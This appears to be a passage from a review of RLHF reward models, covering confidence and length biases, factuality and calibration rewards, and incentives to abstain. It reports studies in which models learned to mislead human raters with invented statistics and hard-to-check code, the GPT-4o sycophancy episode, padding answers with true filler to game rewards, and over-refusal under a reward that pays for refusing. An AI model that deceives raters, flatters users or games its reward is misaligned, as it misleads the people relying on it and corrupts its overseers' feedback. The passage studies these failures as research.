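The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate, and its confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Its accuracy on MMLU multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the correction a success. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the changes.

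Lamparth and colleagues point out that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models already prefer answers without hedges. A hedge adds tokens, so the penalty also lowers the reward for hedging directly. Some of the shift towards confidence may come from this direct effect and not from a search for other ways to earn reward. The increase in confidence was small compared with the fall in accuracy. Shorter answers leave less room to work out a fact before stating it, which could explain part of that fall without any change in confidence. The demonstration involves only one policy and one reward model.

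### Why tests of the reward model miss it

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test of a reward model on a fixed set of answers can rule out substitution. Their proof uses a simple case in which the reward is length plus confidence plus quality, although only quality matters. A correction removes length. The policy then trains with the usual penalty for drifting from its starting point, whose strength is β. If each feature varies by the same amount in the starting policy's answers, and quality and confidence are uncorrelated, the correction has these effects on the trained policy:

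change in average confidence = −(correlation of length with confidence) / β

change in average quality = −(correlation of length with quality) / β

These correlations describe the answers the policy wrote before training. If its longer answers tend to contain more hedges, length and confidence are negatively correlated, and removing the reward for length makes the trained policy more confident. If its longer answers tend to be better, removing the reward for length also loses the gain in quality that the reward produced. The table applies the formulas to four invented starting policies, with β = 1.

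| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | None | +0.5 | The correction works |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Quality improves, but so does overconfidence |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Confidence replaces length, and quality falls |
| 0 | +0.5 | None | −0.5 | The correction removes something useful |

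The corrected reward model is identical in all four cases, so testing it on a fixed set of answers gives the same result in each case, even if developers know the true quality of every answer. RewardBench 2's accuracy score is a test of this kind. The cases differ only in the answers that the policy tends to write, so developers have to look at those answers to tell the cases apart.

There is some evidence that this matters for published methods. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested an earlier correction for length, by Huang and colleagues, on five reward models. Across all answers pooled, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But developers choose among answers to the same question, and in that comparison the four newer models favoured shorter answers after the correction. For three of them, this preference was stronger than their original length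 preference in either direction. When the corrected models chose the best of many mathematics answers, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one of them. Fein and colleagues' method did better in the same re-test, improving results for four of the five models, but the re-test covered only their correction for length, not the one for hedging.

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none was reported in enough detail to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it to another feature. The missing evidence doesn't mean that all 30 failed. The reports on twelve of them described better answers from the policy, but not whether other features had changed.

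### What this implies for the three remedies

PPO-M and PPO-C have the best evidence on this point, because Leng and colleagues trained policies and measured their accuracy, calibration and general ability. However, they didn't report whether the answers became longer, more flattering or more assertive. A policy that is no longer rewarded for writing "Confidence: 9" on a weak answer could still be rewarded for an assertive tone in the sentences before it. A developer could check for this by removing the stated scores and asking people to rate how confident the rest sounds.

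Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only reward models, so they can't show what a policy would do after their correction. Retraining the reward model could also shift its bias to another feature. If confident answers also tend to contain jargon, a reward model that has learned to ignore confidence can still predict many of the raters' choices by giving jargon more weight. The researchers partly addressed this by correcting several features together, which reduced the preference for length, jargon and vagueness. The model could still give more weight to features left out of the correction.

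Fein and colleagues' correction for hedging involves no retraining, so the reward model can't learn a new shortcut, though the policy still can. The correction also changes the size of the rewards. In one of the Skywork models, removing the hedging direction reduced the average gap between chosen and rejected answers from 20.2 points to 5.2. This hardly affects RewardBench 2 results, which depend only on which answer scores highest. But the policy's training balances the reward against a penalty for drifting from its starting point. If developers leave that penalty unchanged, it becomes roughly four times as strong relative to the reward. The policy would then change less, and could seem less overconfident simply because it had learned less from the reward.

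Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model with at least two different starting policies, using either short training runs or best-of-n selection. Developers should report how accuracy, length, confidence and flattery change, along with the size of the rewards before and after. For a correction aimed at confidence, best-of-n is a good first test because it takes little compute. A developer could generate 16 answers to each of several hundred questions with known answers, then select the answer scored highest by the original reward model and the one scored highest by the corrected model. If the corrected model's selections contain more hedges but are correct no more often, and hedges are equally common in correct and wrong answers, the correction has changed only the tone.

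## What happens to answers trained on such a reward

A reward model's preference for confidence only matters if it changes the answers that people read. We can calculate the effect in a simple case. Suppose that

reward = 0.2 × truth + 0.8 × confidence

where truth might be the share of an answer's claims that are correct. Among a policy's answers to a question, truth and confidence each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and they are unrelated. Best-of-16 selection returns the answer with the highest reward.

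On average, the highest of 16 draws from a bell curve lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The reward has a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.82, so the selected answer exceeds the average by

confidence: 1.77 × 0.8 / 0.82 ≈ 1.7 standard deviations

truth: 1.77 × 0.2 / 0.82 ≈ 0.4 standard deviations

Truth improves because it has some weight in the reward, but choosing among the 16 answers on truth alone would have improved it by 1.77. With 1,000 answers to choose from instead of 16, confidence rises by 3.1 and truth by 0.8, so confidence still gains four times as much as truth. Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of strength β gives the same ratio, raising confidence by 0.8/β and truth by 0.2/β.

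The result changes if truth and confidence are related:

| Correlation between truth and confidence | Change in confidence | Change in truth |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +1.7 | +1.2 |
| 0 | +1.7 | +0.4 |
| −0.25 | +1.7 | 0 |
| −0.5 | +1.7 | −0.5 |

If confident answers are false often enough, selection makes answers less true even though the reward gives truth a positive weight. This could happen with the knuckle question if the policy states the legend without hedging and mentions the small studies only when it gets the answer right. Confidence rises by about 1.7 in every row, so a developer who measured only tone couldn't tell which row applied.

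Also, selection can change a trait only if the policy's answers differ in it, so a policy that always sounds certain can't become more certain this way. If confidence varied only a quarter as much across the policy's answers, selection would raise truth and confidence by 1.25 of their own standard deviations each.

### What raters accept before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how convincing and how accurate a model's answers were on two tasks, before and after training.

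In the first task, Llama-2-7B read passages of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about the passage, and argued for its choice. One version learned from a reward model that imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and another from a reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena. In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was rewarded for writing programs that passed the two easiest of the benchmark's tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because people in a pilot study typically checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

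People then judged whether the outputs were correct. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew which outputs came from the trained model.

| Measure | Questions, reward from judged arguments | Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programs |
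|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong judgements, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy improved little or not at all. With the Chatbot Arena reward, it went from about 52% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing, according to a later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll. With the reward from judged arguments, people judging the trained model's answers did worse than chance.

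The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in accuracy can't explain the increases. The row is based on roughly 100 wrong outputs per setting, but increases this large are unlikely to be due to chance. People weren't trying less hard either, since they used the full three minutes on both versions' answers and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

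The trained model argued more convincingly for its wrong answers. In one answer about open-access journals, it invented economic statistics to support the wrong choice, and a reader cited them as a reason for agreeing. Its programs were more tangled, so students relied on tests instead of reading the code. One faulty program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the student's first test.

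Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct outputs only. These models became more accurate, human approval rose slightly or fell, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the persuasive errors.

### A reward model that never saw the passage

The main criticism of this experiment is that the models had little chance to learn which answers were true. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. They could reward an argument for sounding good, but couldn't check it against the passage. The policy saw only the beginning of the passage, which GPT-4o judged insufficient to answer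 the question in 86–88% of cases.

When the critics repeated the training, the policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time. A model that always answers "B" is right about half the time on two-choice questions, and it can still earn more reward by arguing better for "B".

Chandna and colleagues then corrected the Chatbot Arena version. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depends on the set-up as well as the preference labels.

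Wen's team replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real raters don't have time to check everything. This is partly right, since a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, and people given three minutes also judged without having read most of it. But the original paper doesn't mention the cuts, and a developer who wanted accurate answers would be unlikely to hide the passage from the policy. The question-answering results are best treated as evidence about cases where neither the policy nor the reward model has the information needed to determine the correct answer.

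This criticism applies less to the programming result. The critics found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that programs had a strict length limit, which may have encouraged dense code, but they didn't rerun that experiment.

They also didn't repeat the human study, so their corrected model may have become both more accurate and better at making its remaining errors convincing. Suppose training raises accuracy from 49% to 72%, as in their run, and acceptance of wrong answers from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in Wen and colleagues' study. The share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted then falls from 24% (0.51 × 0.467) to 20% (0.28 × 0.702), so fewer answers mislead people even though the wrong ones are more convincing.

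### Training on "Love" reactions

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can give a model an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in deployed products, where the feedback came from users instead of paid raters. Two companies have described the effects of such training.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict which of the company's chatbot messages would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that people can attach to a message. About 0.1% of messages received one. Across ten versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly for Love reactions, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the live reaction rate.

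They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight given to predicted Love reactions. They also trained all three on rewards for helpfulness and safety. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Measure | No weight on Love | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
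| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses to test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 1,280 reactions per million messages instead of 1,000. Training changed every response to produce these 280 extra reactions, and more than 99.8% of messages still received none.

The farewells show how training can amplify a pattern in the labels. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. After training with the strongest weighting, the model used "bye" almost four times as often. In one case it kept saying goodbye to someone who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on Love reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

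The reward model's high correlation with live reactions didn't prevent this, because answers containing "bye" really do tend to get hearts. Han and colleagues also found the reward model poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone. They don't report whether the trained models became less accurate. The helpfulness score comes from another reward model, trained on annotators' preferences, so its fall shows that the users' reward and the annotators' reward diverged. Adding any goal would probably cause some of that fall, since it leaves less of the training for the others.

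### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning that it agreed with and flattered users at the expense of truth. A sycophantic model might tell someone who worries about cracking their knuckles that they are right to worry.

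In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a fuller account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

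OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the company published no test of the thumbs reward on its own, so we can't tell how much sycophancy the ratings caused. But the episode shows how user approval can hide a fault. Before the release, a small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, so a model trained to earn thumbs-up is likely to do well in them. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because of the good user results.

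A sycophantic model may drop a correct answer as soon as the user objects, whereas an overconfident one may defend a wrong answer. Someone who doesn't check the facts could approve of either response.

### Do tests reward guessing?

Language models might bluff even if raters did not favour confident answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance, however unlikely the guess is to be right. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing someone's birthday, it earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying it doesn't know.

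Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but might still score that response below a passable answer containing false claims. A developer who keeps whichever version of a model scores highest on such tests will tend to keep the one that guesses.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that many errors arise before raters or tests have any influence. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only to predict text would be expected to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong, because no pattern in the text would help it work out a date it failed to memorise.

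They also cite evidence that training on preference labels, with either RLHF or direct preference optimization, reduces some false claims, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Such training might well make a model less likely to repeat the knuckle legend, which is a common misconception. The evidence counts against any claim that training on raters' choices only makes answers more persuasive.

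Their proof concerns the best strategy for a test-taker and doesn't measure how much test scores influence the models that developers release, or how much raters' preferences add. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) treats the two explanations as complementary. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also blames both, and claims that a plausible invention gets more reward than admitting ignorance. Fein and colleagues' results support a similar point about hedging, since nearly all the reward models they tested scored a plain wrong answer higher than a hedged one.

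### Telling the two causes apart

The two explanations predict different changes in the answers. Grading only on whether the letter is right discourages "I don't know" but not hedging, because "I think it's B" gets the same mark as "B". Raters who dislike doubt discourage both hedging and "I don't know".

| Observation | If raters' preferences are the cause | If test scoring is the cause |
|---|---|---|
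| Hedges in the answers a model gives | They become rarer | They stay about as common |
| Where confidence rises most | Questions that raters can't check | Questions like those on the tests |
| Training on preference labels alone, with no selection by test score | Confidence still rises | Confidence doesn't rise |
| Deducting points for wrong answers on tests | Little change in tone | More "I don't know" |

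One of the rewards in Wen and colleagues' study credited only correct outputs, like a test that gives one point or none. People's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less under this reward than under the rewards that imitated human judgement, so this kind of scoring doesn't easily explain why errors became more convincing. But the question-answering model had to pick one of two answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether such a reward makes a model guess when it could decline to answer.

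Leng and colleagues changed only how the reward treated stated confidence, and their policies became better calibrated on all six question sets. This is good evidence that the reward affects a policy's stated confidence, although it doesn't rule out a further effect from test scores.

In 2026, however, Lamparth and colleagues found no change in the policy's stated confidence in runs without a length penalty, although the reward model strongly penalises hedges. According to the third row of the table, stated confidence should rise if raters' preferences are the cause, so this result counts against that explanation, at least for this policy.

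One possible reason is that the policy had little room to change. Meta had already trained this Llama model as an assistant, and its stated confidence was high from the start. If its answers to a question differed little in confidence, selecting among them would have changed confidence little, as in the best-of-16 calculation. The reward model's lower scores for hedged answers may also have changed the wording of answers without changing the confidence the policy stated when prompted. Repeating the experiment with a policy that still hedges often, and counting its hedges, would test both possibilities.

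A more decisive experiment would vary both causes at once. Researchers could train four copies of such a policy on the same questions and allow "I don't know" as an answer. Two copies would use an ordinary reward model, and two would use one corrected for hedging. Within each pair, the researchers would select the best version of one copy with a test that ignores wrong answers, and the best version of the other with a test that deducts points for them. If correcting the reward model brought back hedges and changing the test brought back "I don't know", each explanation would account for a different behaviour. Raters with limited time should also judge the wrong answers from all four copies, because a policy can hedge more often and still be just as convincing when it is wrong.

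## Rewarding checked claims and calibrated confidence directly

Wen and colleagues' models misled people less when they were rewarded only for correct outputs. This suggests rewarding accuracy directly instead of relying on raters to choose accurate answers often enough. Developers do this with a *factuality reward*, which depends on how many of an answer's claims pass a check against documents, or a *calibration reward*, which depends on how well the policy's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Some developers also reward the policy for declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong.

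### Turning checked claims into preference pairs

Training for helpfulness alone can make long answers less accurate. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2 70B on human-written answers, then on pairs of its own answers that it had judged for helpfulness. The second step made its biographies 22% longer. On average, each biography gained 3.5 supported claims and 8.2 unsupported ones.

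Lin and colleagues then added pairs that depend only on facts:

1. The model sorts instructions into those that call for facts, such as a brief history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a story about a pig who goes to the moon.
2. It writes several answers to each factual instruction.
3. A checker calculates the share of each answer's claims that retrieved passages support.
4. The answer with the highest share becomes the chosen one and the answer with the lowest share the rejected one. The researchers drop the pair if the two answers differ by more than half a point in helpfulness on a five-point scale.

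| Training | Supported claims per biography | Unsupported claims per biography | Wins against the helpfulness-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers only | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| With helpfulness pairs | 24.6 | 35.0 | – |
| With factuality pairs | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| With both kinds of pair | 23.7 | 30.3 | 51.7% |
| Full FLAME | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |

Training on factuality pairs alone lowered helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, but training on both kinds of pairs did not. In the earlier training stage, full FLAME also replaces the human-written answers to factual instructions with the model's own.

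A pilot experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model explains this change. Lin and colleagues built pairs in which the model wrote the chosen answer with access to Wikipedia-style passages and the rejected one without them. The chosen answers were more accurate, but after training on these pairs the model made 34.9 unsupported claims per biography, compared with 20.7 when it was trained on pairs in which it wrote both answers without the passages. The researchers think that such pairs teach a model to state things it doesn't know. A developer who always labels the best-researched answer as chosen may therefore teach the policy to write equally detailed answers without the knowledge to support them.

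### Checking answers during training

FLAME fixes its pairs before training starts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, instead checked each new answer as the policy wrote it. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which has the policy write several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Their reward is

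reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × J

Here T is the number of claims that VeriScore finds in the answer, and F is the number it finds support for. J is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much the reward depends on detail and on the judge's preference. The table shows how different weights affected Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over six sets of questions. GPT-4o judged which answers won.

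| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

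The reward that produced the best factuality results also produced the least helpful answers. The policy had learned to add correct but general statements. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details, and then listed facts about immigration law. The judge's vote corrected much of this, but giving detail more weight brought the problem back. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did not have people check the answers because, they say, it would have been too expensive.

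Checking claims can also be slow. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, and the team cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids searching during training by preparing a checklist of facts for each question in advance. Without parallel processing, its reward took 57 seconds to compute, compared with 235 for VeriScore. However, the preparation took about 20 hours, and any errors or gaps in the checklist make the reward less reliable.

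Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, replaced the graded score with pass or fail. A language model compares the whole answer with retrieved documents, and the reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. Adding true filler to a false answer therefore can't raise its reward. But a false claim that no document mentions will pass, and long answers are more likely to fail. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, ten claims are all right 60% of the time, and fifty only 8% of the time. The policy could learn to say very little, so the method relies on the penalty for drifting from the starting model to keep answers informative.

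In their tests on Qwen3-8B, this reward reduced the share of incorrect claims in long answers by 39.3%, while the number of correct claims hardly changed. Scores on AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness, fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% after training on a graded VeriScore reward. The drop was small partly because the researchers stopped training if the model's score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

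### Five methods under equal conditions

Each of these results comes from the developers of the method, who chose their own models, questions and judges. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, a reproducibility study, tested five methods independently. It covers FLAME and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method, which it calls FactGRPO, along with three others:

- **FactAlign** trains on whole answers and single sentences that a checker has marked as good or bad.
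- **KnowRL** rewards correct short answers and gives a smaller reward for refusing.
- **FAITH** estimates whether the model knows the answer and puts this estimate in the prompt.

The researchers first repeated each method in its original setting, and none reproduced in full. FactAlign's published model held up best, making 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than its starting model. But when the researchers used the method to train a smaller model without part of the data, that model got worse. FLAME raised the share of supported claims in biographies by 2.6 points over standard training, about half the published gain. It won only 37.7% of helpfulness comparisons instead of 51.2%, perhaps because the researchers had to use substitutes for the reward models that its developers hadn't released.

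An accuracy score that leaves out refusals can mislead, even when the improvement is real. KnowRL's published model raised accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 2.0% to 5.7%, as its developers had reported. But it refused 93% of the questions and answered only two of 500 correctly, compared with nine for the model it started from.

The researchers then applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting models in the same way. The F1 column counts only claims relevant to the question, with a target of 20 supported claims.

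| Method | Supported claims per biography | Share of claims supported | F1, relevant claims only | Correct on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 12.0 | 35.1% | 0.325 | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8% | 0.324 | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3% | 0.326 | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1% | 0.291 | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 34.2% | 0.342 | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4% | 0.036 | 17.0% |

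No method substantially improved on the untrained model. FAITH had the highest share of supported claims only because it answered a request for a biography with about three words. FactGRPO's small gain in F1 is statistically significant with a target of 20 claims, but not with a target of 23. FactGRPO also lost 18 points on TruthfulQA, nearly all of them during the preliminary training on example answers, before the factuality reward had any effect.

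These comparisons tested the methods under equal conditions, but not always favourable ones. The researchers trained each method once, adjusting only a small set of added parameters, and FactGRPO got about 11% of its published training steps. FLAME's preliminary training used answers from Llama-2 70B, although its main lesson is that a model should learn from its own answers. The study therefore shows that the methods' published gains are hard to reproduce and don't readily carry over to another model and a smaller training budget, but it can't show that the methods fail when run as originally designed.

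### True but irrelevant claims

The study also examined which responses received high rewards. One FactGRPO model, trained without the judge's vote, was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It wrote that it had no information about him, explained what garden designers do, and named some famous ones. The response's factuality term was 0.93 out of 1.

With the published weights, the judge's vote could not have prevented this. The untrained model's typical biography has 12 supported claims out of about 28 and scores roughly 0.42. Adding the judge's 0.1 would still leave it far below the answer about garden designers. The popular knuckle answer, padded with nine correct facts about the hand, would score 9/11, or 0.82, while a true answer with one supported claim would score 1/2, or at most 0.60 with the judge's vote.

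FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in an answer, which the study calls filler, but this doesn't show that training on the reward made the model add more filler. Filler appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, and in 36–46% of those from the methods that gave long answers. The short training run may have given the model little time to learn to raise its reward with filler, a behaviour Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had seen in their own longer runs.

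The researchers also scored every method's answers with every other method's reward. The rewards disagreed, though they should roughly agree if they all measured factuality. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's answers above FLAME's own, while the KnowRL and FAITH rewards did the reverse. FLAME did not significantly outperform the untrained model on any of the four benchmarks. FactGRPO's reward favoured its own model's answers only because the other models didn't use the format it requires. A factuality reward can therefore favour answers for their length, brevity or format, much like a reward model trained on human choices.

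### Setting the weights

Adding rewards together lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another. FactGRPO's judge can add 0.1, the same as a gain of about 10 percentage points in precision. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) gives relevance much more weight in one training stage. It adds a relevance score of 0 or 1 to the share of claims that a judge could verify and the share that match the model's own reasoning. An irrelevant answer therefore loses as much reward as one with no verifiable claims.

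An LLM judge usually scores relevance, so giving relevance more weight also gives the judge's preferences more influence. In FactGRPO the judge compares whole answers, so it may also reward flattery or a confident tone. With enough weight on relevance, the policy would again be learning mostly from preferences.

Lin and colleagues compared two ways of combining factuality with helpfulness. Keeping separate preference pairs for each gave a win rate of 51.7%, with 44.9% of claims supported. Choosing pairs by a weighted sum, in which 20 points of factual precision counted as much as one point of helpfulness, gave 50.1% and 45.1%. The differences are small, so including a factuality score probably matters more than how developers combine it with helpfulness.

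The reproducibility study suggests crediting only claims that are both supported and relevant. This would remove the reward for facts about garden design, but automatic relevance checks are unreliable. When two of the researchers labelled a sample of claims by hand, they agreed with the automatic check on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. A reward based on this check would often deny credit to useful details.

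### Paying for honest confidence

Calibration rewards avoid the problem of counting claims by using questions with known answers. The policy gives an answer and states its confidence, q, between 0 and 1. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where correct is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared part is the Brier score, a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability.

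Suppose a model is right 60% of the time. If it states 0.6, a right answer earns 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 and a wrong one −0.36, for an average of 0.36. If it states 1.0, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, for an average of 0.20. In general, for a model that is right with probability p,

average reward = p² − (q − p)²

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalises any gap between stated and actual confidence. Bluffing lowers the reward by 0.16 in this example, but stating 0.7 instead of 0.6 lowers it by only 0.01, so the incentive to correct a small error is weak.

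With the Brier score as the penalty, a model gains nothing by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence. This avoids the penalty but gives a total reward of exactly 0, and an honest attempt with any chance of success does better on average. Not every proper scoring rule has this property. Under the logarithmic rule, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is lower than the reward for the deliberate error. Damani and colleagues prove that a rule whose penalties have a suitable upper limit avoids this problem.

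They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one paragraph, and removed some of the needed paragraphs so that the model would often have reason to doubt its answers. They then compared this reward with one that credited only correct answers. The "other tests" are six sets of questions from outside the training data.

| Measure | Reward for correctness only | With the Brier score |
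|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUC of confidence, HotpotQA | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy, other tests | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, other tests | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUC of confidence, other tests | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The rise in AUC means the model's confidence became a better guide to which answers were right. Leng and colleagues' PPO-M and PPO-C, which used reward-model scores in place of known answers, mostly lowered confidence without making it a better guide. On the other tests, the correctness-only reward also left calibration slightly worse than before training (0.46 against 0.40). No rater was involved, so this result somewhat supports Kalai and colleagues' view that grading alone can encourage overconfidence.

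The method still leaves a large calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions. The reward also covers only the number the policy states, so a sentence could sound certain while the number beside it is low.

### Paying for "I don't know"

A policy can also express doubt by declining to answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average, so answering scores better than abstaining only when p is above 50%. Changing the reward for abstaining moves this threshold. The table shows the effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which answered questions from the CRAG benchmark using retrieved documents.

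| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −1 to 0 reduced correct answers by 3.7 points and wrong answers by 20.1. Raising it further to +0.5 reduced correct answers by another 6.1 points and wrong answers by only another 3.6. Wei, Yang and colleagues conclude that 0 is best, but they measure success as correct answers minus wrong ones, which is the formula they trained on. Someone asking about drug doses might reasonably prefer +0.5 because it produces fewer wrong answers.

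When the same model was trained with RLHF instead, it gave wrong answers 57.8% of the time, averaged over four benchmarks without retrieved documents, compared with 53.1% before training and 20.5% with TruthRL. With retrieved documents, RLHF reduced wrong answers from 54.1% to 49.6%, and TruthRL reduced them to 18.8%. So preference training didn't always make the model less truthful, but in both settings it left far more wrong answers than TruthRL, whose reward was designed for truthfulness.

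KnowRL shows what can go wrong when the reward for abstaining is too high. It gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for refusing. If the model has probability p of being correct, an attempt earns 3p − 1 on average, so refusing earns more whenever p is below two thirds. On difficult questions, small models are almost always below that. In the reproducibility study, four of five training runs ended with the model refusing 97–100% of questions. The run that followed the published method closely, including its preliminary training and lower learning rate, kept refusals near 0.2%. That run used the same point values as the other four, so this part of the reward still favoured refusing hard questions, but the policy hadn't learned to do so.

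Abstaining also discards information. Someone asking about knuckle cracking learns more from "Probably not, I think" than from "I don't know", and would learn still more from a stated confidence of 70%. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, the model still gives an answer along with its confidence, so the reader can decide whether 70% is enough.

### Should preference labels have any say about truth?

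One position is that developers should use preference labels only for tone and usefulness, and check truth separately. Lin and colleagues argue that a single score gives too little weight to facts, citing Hosking and colleagues among others. Raters miss errors in assertive text, and hiring more raters makes this problem worse on questions that most people get wrong. A checker can at least open the sources, and a developer can inspect its verdict on each claim, whereas a preference label contains no reasons. When the answers are known, the results of Damani and colleagues and of Wei, Yang and colleagues support this position well.

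One objection is that most questions have no checkable answer. Someone who asks whether to accept a job or how to comfort a friend wants good judgement, which has no answer key. Even for factual questions, there is no reliable way to verify a long answer, according to Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. Raters do notice some errors, so removing truth from the preference labels would leave many claims with no check at all.

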